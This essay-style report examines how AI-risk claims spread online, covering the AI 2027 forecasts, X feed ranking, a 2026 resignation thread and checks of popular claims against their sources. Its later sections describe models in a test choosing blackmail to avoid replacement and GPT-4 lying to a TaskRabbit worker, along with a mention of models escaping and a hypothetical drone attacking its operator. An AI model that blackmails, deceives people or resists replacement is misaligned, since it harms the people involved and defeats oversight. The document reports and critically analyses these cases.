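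A distinct position can be hard to give up. Someone who runs a newsletter called *AI Panic* would probably lose subscribers by deciding that the panic was justified, and a writer known for warnings faces the same risk in deciding that they were unfounded. Some writers still admit mistakes. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checks his predictions from March 2025 and finds that he expected too little progress. He also finds that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But Todd's readers can easily forgive him for having been less alarmed than the evidence warranted.

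### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's sequel, *AI 2027*, appeared as a free website in April 2025. In AXRP's *50* (2026), his co-author Eli Lifland explains that they could not find good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. Theirs follows the month-by-month rise of OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses each generation of AI to help build the next. Late in the story, readers choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though a very small group holds most of the power.

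Kokotajlo and Lifland posted a copy of the scenario on the EA Forum but told readers to use the website instead, because it has a dashboard beside the text that updates as they scroll. The website also links to the research papers behind the forecasts. Lightcone designed the website and claims about 30 per cent of the credit for the scenario's impact.

Almost a million people visited the site in its first few weeks. By December 2025, it had about 5 million users and 10 million page views, or two views per user, compared with five on LessWrong. Lightcone estimates that articles, videos and posts about the scenario reached around 100 million more people. The two most popular videos account for only about 13 million, so most of the estimate comes from news stories and social media posts, which are much harder to count. The US vice president read the scenario. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI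 Futures Project, lists testimony he gave to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

One blogger had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, so he examined the computer model behind its dates. He suspected the scenario had gone viral because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous.

Much of the dispute concerned time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months. After five years it will have doubled ten times and be about a thousand times longer. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes six months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The time needed for every future doubling put together is

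6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9² + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite after those same five years. A small assumption about acceleration can therefore matter more than years of data. The *AI 2027* team agreed to drop one of its arguments for acceleration and admitted that a graph it had tweeted did not represent the model's typical results. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred a different method, based on how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies.

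### How the dates changed

The title misled many people about what its authors believed. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for the key breakthroughs, but his median was 2028, meaning he thought they were as likely as not to have happened by then. The authors mentioned this in a footnote. They considered setting the story a year later, but decided it would take a lot of work and change little.

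Since then they have also changed which breakthrough they forecast. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
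|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 most likely; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors: probably 2027 |

After the December forecast, several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their date for the end of the world. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. The authors accept that they had not made their old medians or their new most likely year prominent. They had also put the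 old most likely year in the title of *AI 2027*, which made the newspapers' mistake easy to make.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Later data raised the pace to about 75 per cent, and the same calculation then gives August 2027 to December 2028. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's forecast date for an automated coder to more than a year earlier.

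The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster, a speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

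This is strong evidence that the scenario was closer to the truth than most of its critics expected, but weaker evidence for a particular year. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the authors' methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. In August, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up a chance of under 4 per cent by November, and they could not say with confidence why it had been wrong. They also want AI development to slow down, so an early date helps their case. But they had moved their dates later when progress was disappointing, even though this brought embarrassing headlines.

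El Louadi had dismissed the scenario a year earlier as speculation. His main evidence included a fall in annual gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

### How typical the members are

A small number of writers can produce a large share of a forum's posts. In November 2025, 41 people paid to attend a residency at Lightcone's campus in Berkeley, where they had to publish every day. They wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and 11 of the 20 with the highest karma. Surveys also overrepresent active members. In the LessWrong survey for 2024, 27 per cent of respondents had written a post that moderators chose for the front page, a figure that the organiser refused to believe was true of users in general.

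The best-known members are not typical of the forums. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, is close to certain of disaster, but the median respondent to the 2024 survey gave a 30 per cent chance that some catastrophe, from AI or anything else, would wipe out at least 90 per cent of humanity by 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 10 to 65 per cent. In a smaller survey of 59 people, posted on the EA Forum in February 2026, the median estimate was 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent loss of control this century. Most respondents saw catastrophe as a serious risk but expected humanity to avoid it.

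They are an even poorer guide to the general public. A group that is nine-tenths male and has more than five times as many libertarians as conservatives would not represent any country's voters, even if every member answered the survey. Reddit has a broader membership, and its users were talking about art and jobs in 2023, much as makers of videos critical of AI were in 2026. Forum members took AI seriously long before most people did, and according to Todd's evidence the public was still underestimating it in 2025. Their early interest is a good reason to read their forecasts, but someone who has spent years on LessWrong may struggle to guess what will convince a newcomer.

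## Posts on X and feed ranking: which arguments spread

X, formerly Twitter, selects posts for each user with a program that predicts how that user will react, whereas LessWrong relies largely on members' votes. A post's view and reply counts on X are public, but only the company can see how the program ranked it.

### How a feed gets its order

Engagement-based ranking means ordering a feed by predicted clicks, watch time, replies or shares. Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023, when the main steps were these:

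1. The system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each user, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed.
2. A neural network estimated the chance that the user would like each post, repost it, reply to it, and so on.
3. The system multiplied each chance by a fixed weight and added up the results to get a score.
4. It sorted the posts by score, removed those from blocked accounts, spread out posts by the same author and mixed in advertisements.

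A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a joke about chatbots, a 1 per cent chance of reposting it and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying. The joke scores

0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.062.

Now suppose the same user has only a 2 per cent chance of liking a post that says AI will kill everyone, a 1 per cent chance of reposting it, and a 2 per cent chance of replying. With insulting replies counted the same as friendly ones, that post scores 0.29 and appears well above the joke, although the user is less likely to enjoy it.

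The formula also gave a weight of −74 to muting an author or asking to see less of a post, so a 0.3 per cent chance of either would lower the alarming post's score to 0.068, about the same as the joke's. X has changed its system since then, so these weights show how such a formula works but are weak evidence of what the system favoured in 2026.

### What studies of ranking have found

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's feed in February 2023 and published the results in 2025. They had roughly 800 users judge posts from their own ranked feeds and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the ranking algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the newest ones, and 46 per cent expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but not its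 political posts, which made them feel worse about their opponents. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but may also have shown people fewer posts from the other side.

Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy had tested more than 105,000 versions of its headlines on readers. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 1.4 per cent would become about 1.43. Sad words increased clicks, but words associated with fear slightly reduced them, which counts against the common view that fear sells.

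Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of posts in a feed changes how people feel. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that moved existing posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down their feeds. After ten days, their warmth toward the other party had shifted slightly, by about two points on a 100-point scale, rising in people who saw fewer such posts and falling in people who saw more.

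None of these studies looked at posts about AI risk, so they do not prove that ranking favours such posts. A feed that rewards anger might promote a thread accusing companies of recklessness over an explanation of instrumental convergence, which gives readers nobody to be angry with. Posts that mock "doomers" should benefit from anger as much as posts that attack AI companies, so ranking may spread the argument between the two sides more than it helps either one.

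Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025), in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, sorted 157 popular YouTube videos about AI into themes by their titles and descriptions, and checked which keywords were associated with more views, likes and comments. Of these videos, 23 were about ethical and existential risks and 43 were about advances in AI. The keywords associated with popularity included "conscious", "escape" and "scared", but also "lego", "monopoly" and "flipbooks". Words typical of speculation about the future, such as "implications" and "potential", were associated with lower scores on the study's own popularity index.

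Omeonga wa Kayembe concludes that discussion of ethical and existential risks drives engagement, as do creative uses of AI, but the evidence is thin. The study compared 2,001 keywords across 157 videos, so many would match popularity by chance, and a word that appears in only one popular video will look like a reason for its success. The sample also contained only videos that had already done well, so we can learn little from it about why others failed. In the much larger count of AI videos from 2026, videos on existential risk got only about 2 per cent of the views.

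### The resignation thread of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, that the people building these systems believed they could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press. He thought many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not understood what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had understood but felt they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down,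 and wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

The thread makes only the first of the four claims in the core argument for AI risk, that AI will exceed human ability. It doesn't explain why a machine would harm anyone. Readers got an insider's word that other insiders were afraid, which is much easier to repeat than a chain of reasoning.

According to Lambert, Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. That evening, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.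 Samuel Marks, another research lead there, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

Hubinger's number became as famous as the thread. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that researchers may use such a figure to express enormous uncertainty, while other people hear it as they would a Boeing safety chief announcing a one in ten chance of disaster before take-off. Many people took the post for a blunder or for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Hubinger meant the next ten years, but five days later paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reported his estimate as more than 10 per cent "this decade", which would leave only about four years. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-caused disasters seriously.

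The opening post got half of its views within about half a day and almost nine-tenths within two days. Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits*, counted 86 million views by the next morning. The total passed 110 million later that day and 150 million the day after, reached 169 million by 13 September, and stood at 173 million on 25 September. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so one person can count several times without reading it. The figure of 24.1 million given earlier seems to be for another post in the thread, and if so, most people who saw the opening post did not reach that one.

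Politicians reacted just as fast. Bernie Sanders took up the thread on X the next day, proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty. Ough (2026) points out in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action.

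Zeteo reports that by the next night Coxon was on CNN, telling Anderson Cooper that he feared self-improving AI more than current models. He already had a Wikipedia article by then. He said he would not profit if his warning raised Anthropic's value, because he had left before his shares vested (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*). The country singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

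The effect may have gone beyond X. Data from the polling firm Blue Rose Research suggested that the salience of AI, or how much it is on people's minds, rose more in a week than it had in the past year. But the thread was not the only AI news that week. OpenAI's leaders had just published their own warnings, and Kokotajlo's interview with Rogan came out on the same day.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not dispute the warning either, saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He then published his essay calling for pacing AI development. He wanted outside evaluators to have lasting, employee-like access to companies' models. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls his proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down.

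Journalists complained that the thread was vague. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, wanted emails, screenshots and specific decisions that had gone wrong, and thought that without them Coxon would cause more anxiety than change. She is right that the thread lacked evidence. She also complained that he gave people nothing to do, which is less fair because he proposed slowing down and perhaps a temporary ban, though only in the sixth of seven posts.

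### Why this thread and not the others

Several people had already resigned over similar fears. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's thread with two of these resignations. Jan Leike's from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who had warned that "the world is in peril", resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about a million views in two days. Any explanation has to account for a gap in views of at least 28 times.

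Some people think it was a campaign. The researcher Parker Thayer found that accounts belonging to people worried about extinction had amplified the thread in its first minutes, when reactions matter most to the ranking. He called it the start of a sophisticated public relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI. He also noted that two large funders of AI safety work, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. Musk, whose company owns X, replied that the groundwork for this "psy op" had been laid long before. Within a week, though, Musk said on a podcast that when people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their models dangerous, "I think we should believe them".

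The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) makes a milder version of the charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He argues that Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he joined either company, and that this network helped him choose his timing, but he also finds Coxon's fears "heartfelt". Later that month the publication Pirate Wires claimed that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic, attributes this claim to unnamed sources. If the sources are right, Coxon misled people when he said he was not working with any outside organisation.

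There was clearly some coordination, since newspapers get exclusives by arrangement. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert considers normal. This could explain the post's spread in the first few minutes and the television bookings. It explains the 173 million views much less well, because organisations that could produce such numbers at will would have done so before. MIRI had spent a year promoting a book with nothing like this result. The identity of the early reposters is also weak evidence of a plan, because people who fear extinction are the most likely to follow and repost a worried AI researcher.

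Earlier events are a better explanation. Lichtenberg argues that Hinton's warning in 2023 had to persuade people on its merits alone, whereas by September 2026 the public had turned against data centres. Opinion on data centres was only just turning when Sharma resigned. Forlini also credits the attack on Hugging Face. This explanation fits less well with July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI. The public mostly ignored them, even though news had already broken that OpenAI's models had escaped. People may have found an open letter about policy tools duller than a resignation, and the detailed investigation of the attack did not appear until late August.

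Unlike the people who gave earlier warnings, Coxon immediately received public support from senior people who still worked at the company. Their agreement made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee and gave reporters a second story within hours. Fear alone cannot explain the gap, because the earlier warnings were frightening too.

Ranking and imitation could have turned a modest advantage into an enormous one. Suppose a post starts with a million views, and every 100 views lead to 84 more through reposts and recommendations. Those views lead to others in turn, and the total is

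1 million ÷ (1 − 0.84) ≈ 6 million,

roughly what Leike got. If every 100 views lead to 99.4 more, the total is about 167 million. The starting figure is invented, but the example shows that an audience less than a fifth more willing to pass a post on could account for nearly the whole gap.

Lichtenberg connects this with what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start almost by chance and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma or Hinton. Outsiders also cannot tell how many of the thread's views came from X's recommendations and how many from people sharing it.

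### The backlash

Criticism of people who warn about AI rose sharply within days. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, and each spiked after Coxon resigned.

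Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the government. They included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. Others had no known ties, such as Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who thinks the fears are industry hype. Johnston concludes that the accounts with ties generated or amplified a large part of the backlash.

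His data show that such accounts took part in the backlash, but not how much of it they caused. He found the accounts by searching for phrases he already associated with the attacks, so he would have missed critics who used different words. Counting posts also gives a post that nobody read the same weight as one that millions saw. People who were independently annoyed by the same thread would also produce a spike after 8 September. Johnston's evidence of coordination has much the same weakness as Thayer's, since both found like-minded accounts posting at the same time.

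Johnston also has a stake in the answer. He founded The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that campaigns against AI companies it considers careless and publishes Model Republic, where his analysis appeared. The Midas Project refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. But Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project* records $31,000 in 2024 from Tallinn, one of the two investors in Thayer's account. Johnston himself writes that many well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve scepticism.

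Money does not guarantee attention on either side. Innovation Council Action announced a $100 million campaign in March 2026 with Sacks's endorsement, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that had flopped. Some of the praise and abuse on X was probably bought for less. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers who were likely paid to promote articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers".

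The attacks on METR show how a dispute about policy becomes one about people. Amodei had proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and METR was an obvious candidate. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. It compares the evaluators to the disinformation experts it blames for censorship on social media. An evaluator's independence is a fair subject for criticism, but the chief executive's opinion on immigration has no bearing on whether METR can detect misbehavior by AI agents.

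Lambert describes similar attempts by several factions to discredit Coxon using his personal life and details of his account. Lambert also says researchers who knew Coxon vouched for his sincerity.

### Older quarrels and pile-ons

These fights had gone on for years in a smaller circle. Effective accelerationism, an online movement whose name parodies effective altruism, appeared in 2022 and holds that people should speed up technological progress. Verdon, one of the optimists in *The AI Doc*, became its best-known voice. Supporters put "e/acc" after their names and called their opponents "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists. Some opponents put a pause symbol after theirs, so readers could tell which side someone was on before reading their posts.

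In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. Accelerationists mocked this for years as a call to bomb data centres, usually without mentioning the ban. The proposal was already alarming, but the omission made it sound like a call for terrorism rather than for states to enforce an agreement.

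People worried about AI risk have also joined pile-ons. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu drew widespread criticism on X when he announced Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Some critics objected to the plan itself, but critics also accused him of damaging the reputation of Epoch AI, a research group he had helped to found and that many people in AI safety relied on for data. Johnston collected posts from only one side, so his figures can't be used to compare how often each side does this.

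The accusation that someone is paying to spread fear also predates the Coxon thread. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it, after one of its founders published an essay about his worries. That same week, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, questioned the motives and funding of groups that had criticised his company. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups saw both statements as attempts to intimidate critics. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for a slower pace, and accounts close to Sacks were attacking the two companies together.

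X makes such pile-ons easy. A user can repost an opponent's message with a mocking comment, which sends followers to reply, and under the 2023 weights predicted replies raised a post's ranking. Moderate views give people less to reply to, yet moderate and mixed views are common even among people who post about AI constantly. An analyst used a language model to summarise about 400,000 posts by some 740 influential accounts and identified five groups. Besides people who expect doom and people who want to build as fast as possible, there were those who trust safeguards and institutions, those who want AI models to be open to everyone, and those who doubt that present methods will lead to human-level AI.

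Party politics divides people differently. The same project compared posts on Bluesky, whose users lean left, with posts on Truth Social, whose users lean right. Bluesky was far more hostile to AI, and it was hard to find anyone there who clearly thought it was a force for good, while opinions on Truth Social were widely mixed. The Truth Social sample was small and a language model classified the posts, so only the large difference deserves much weight. People can also be hostile to AI without fearing extinction. As Stewartson's posts show, someone on the left can despise AI companies and still think their warnings are hype.

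## Accuracy: popular claims compared with their sources

Because Hubinger's post was public, readers could see that the blogger had changed its ten-year estimate to one for this decade. Four much better-known claims about AI risk also have public sources, which show what was left out of each claim and who left it out.

### The 96 per cent blackmail rate

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 report on tests of 16 models. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction, that a model with the opposite goal would replace it later that day, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail Kyle in 96 of 100 runs.

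The researchers wrote the emails to rule out milder responses. In the emails, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic wrote that models tended to choose ethical options when they had them, and that at the time it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

People often leave out these conditions when they repeat the result. Sluijs (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment Threat File*, a personal web page, promises to show how helpful AI systems "became insider threats, blackmailing humans, leaking secrets". The page mentions stress tests further down, but its opening reads as a list of real crimes, although the only victims were fictional. Anthropic also made the figure easy to misread. The chart near the top of its account shows five models, all at 79 per cent or more. The full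 chart, much further down, includes four models at 15 per cent or less, and the average across all 16 is about 62 per cent.

A blackmail rate measured within a dilemma also doesn't show how often that dilemma arises. If one email assistant in a million ever faced such a dilemma, a 96 per cent rate would mean about one blackmail attempt per million assistants, rather than 960,000.

Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic calling its setup "extremely contrived", but Anthropic was describing a different test, in which a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Spartz seems to have put "murder" in his video's title because of a detail from that test.

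Researchers did not tell the models to commit blackmail, and the models often did so despite direct orders not to. People who dismiss the result as contrived can therefore also mislead, if listeners conclude that the models were following instructions. Claude also misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. The result is decent evidence that safety training in 2025 could fail under pressure, but poor evidence of what an office assistant would do on an ordinary day.

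### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, tells this story in five lines. GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asks for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asks whether it is a robot. GPT-4 writes to itself that it should make up an excuse, then replies that it has a vision impairment, and the worker provides the answer.

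The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had run the test. Its full transcript, Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much help the model had:

- The prompt told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and supplied a TaskRabbit login and a debit card with $250 on it.
- A researcher did all the clicking and typing, following the model's commands.
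- The worker opened the account without asking anything about robots.
- When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to pass it to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced this idea with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.
- A second puzzle followed, and only then did the worker ask the famous question.
- GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip before it went back to enter the answer. By then the puzzle had expired, so it never got into the account.

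Nobody told GPT-4 to deceive the worker. It produced the excuse itself, which is the part of the story that deserved attention.

Futurism exaggerated the model's independence when it called the episode "a terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control", because a human was operating the browser. It also understated the model's part in the deception by reporting that someone had prompted it to hide that it was a robot. OpenAI had written only that testers prompted it to reason out loud. The Spectator Australia wrote that the chatbot lied "to protect itself", but nothing was threatening it, and its written reasoning does not mention protecting itself.

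Early reporters could not have known about the hint or the failed login, because OpenAI had left them out. But they could have reported, as Cox did for Vice, OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at copying itself and acquiring resources. The test was about those abilities, and the conclusion appears on the same page as the story. Gary Rivlin had less excuse in his later book *AI Valley*, since the transcript was public by then. In a passage that thinkingaides quotes in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, Rivlin suggests that the most frightening thing about GPT-4 may be that it could hire a human and then lie, without mentioning that its instructions were to hire one.

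People who correct the story also make mistakes. The same blogger claims that GPT-4 lied only because staff directed it to log in to the new account. In the transcript, GPT-4 initiates the account check itself, and the researcher steps in only when the model gets stuck. Another post, thinkingaides's *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, calls the model "conscientious", which attributes a human trait to it just as calling it cunning does.

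*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better correction. It describes how heavily researchers had engineered the episode, but also notes that the lie was the model's choice. However, it concludes that GPT-4 was "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it", and one worker who was being paid to help is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

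In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, head of AI testing at the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes told it not to fire. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* reproduces the society's report of his talk.

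According to Channel 4, Vice's article on the story drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Vice, Insider and Fox News all said in their headlines that this was a simulation. As the story spread, people began to leave out that detail. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) quotes a tweet that told the story as fact, with the word "simulation" appearing only in an attached screenshot. An Instagram video checked by PolitiFact added that the drone "had a mind of its own".

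A day after the headlines, Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, not a simulation. The Air Force also denied running any such test. Unlike in the TaskRabbit case, the error was in the source, which the first reporters had repeated fairly accurately.

After Hamilton withdrew his account, there was no evidence left that the test had happened, though a careful reader might still have been suspicious. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human permission to fire could have fired on the human, and whether the Air Force's press office would know about an obscure test at one base. Full Fact could not check which simulations the Air Force had run. Two days after the withdrawal, Axbom (2023) complained that people were already citing the debunked story in writing and in talks.

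### What surveyed experts said about extinction

In their talk *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. The number came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts.

The survey question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a researcher who expected people to survive but lose control for good would also have given a high number. The question had no time limit. About 4,300 researchers received the survey and 738 replied, but most of those who replied never saw this question. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 162 people had answered it, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people. Harris and Raskin restored the words about disempowerment in a *New York Times* essay they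 wrote with Harari, but attributed the result to half of the more than 700 people surveyed.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), a larger survey, received answers from 2,778 researchers. It gave different groups different versions of the question, so no single number can summarize the answers.

| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Time limit | Median | Mean |
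|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of those ways together. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, probably because the question's wording brought a particular danger to mind. The same paper contains figures of 5 and 19 per cent, so people can quote whichever one suits their aim of calming or alarming others. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but their answers depend too much on the wording to measure the risk.

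### The same errors in reassuring accounts

The Spectator's description of a chatbot and the Instagram description of a drone both add human motives that are not in their sources. People often repeat the blackmail result as if it were a real incident, and the survey results as if respondents had answered a simpler question. People also often treat a single scenario as a forecast, as many did with the year in the title of *AI 2027*.

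Writers who think the danger is overblown make these errors too, and Swoboda and colleagues quote several examples in their analysis of popular arguments. The psychologist Steven Pinker imagines a "Doomsday Computer" that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamperproof", and advises people not to build one. The advice is sound, but the main argument for AI risk does not involve malevolence, so readers may wrongly think he has answered it. Mitchell, who was careful about the survey, told *El País* that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Unless she has a reason to think training would produce that concern, she is assuming that software would have a human conscience.

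In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that humans would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. This assumes that the danger would develop slowly and visibly, which it might not. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mostly because of misuse, so anyone who quotes the earlier remark should give its date. Mitchell called the destruction of humanity by AI "very unlikely" without giving a probability or a time period, which makes the claim even harder to check than an estimate of 10 per cent with no time period.

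A reassuring test result can mislead as easily as a frightening one, because a good answer in conversation is limited evidence of what a system will do. Thorstad took comfort from GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours in order to cure cancer faster, but Anthropic found that models which would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail when acting as agents.

### How much simplification is fair

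Communicators can reply that nobody would watch a video with every qualification in it, and that a vivid example can convey a correct argument. Hamilton defended his drone story this way, saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome". Anthropic also had a good reason to remove its models' other options, because doing so let it compare how often each model chose the same harmful act.

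Hamilton's reasoning was sound. A system that earns points for destroying targets has a reason to remove whatever stops it, and penalizing one way of doing so leaves the others open. Robert Miles makes much the same argument with his tea-making robot, which he presents as imaginary. Hamilton presented his story as a real test, and people who later learned that it had not happened may have dismissed the argument along with the story.

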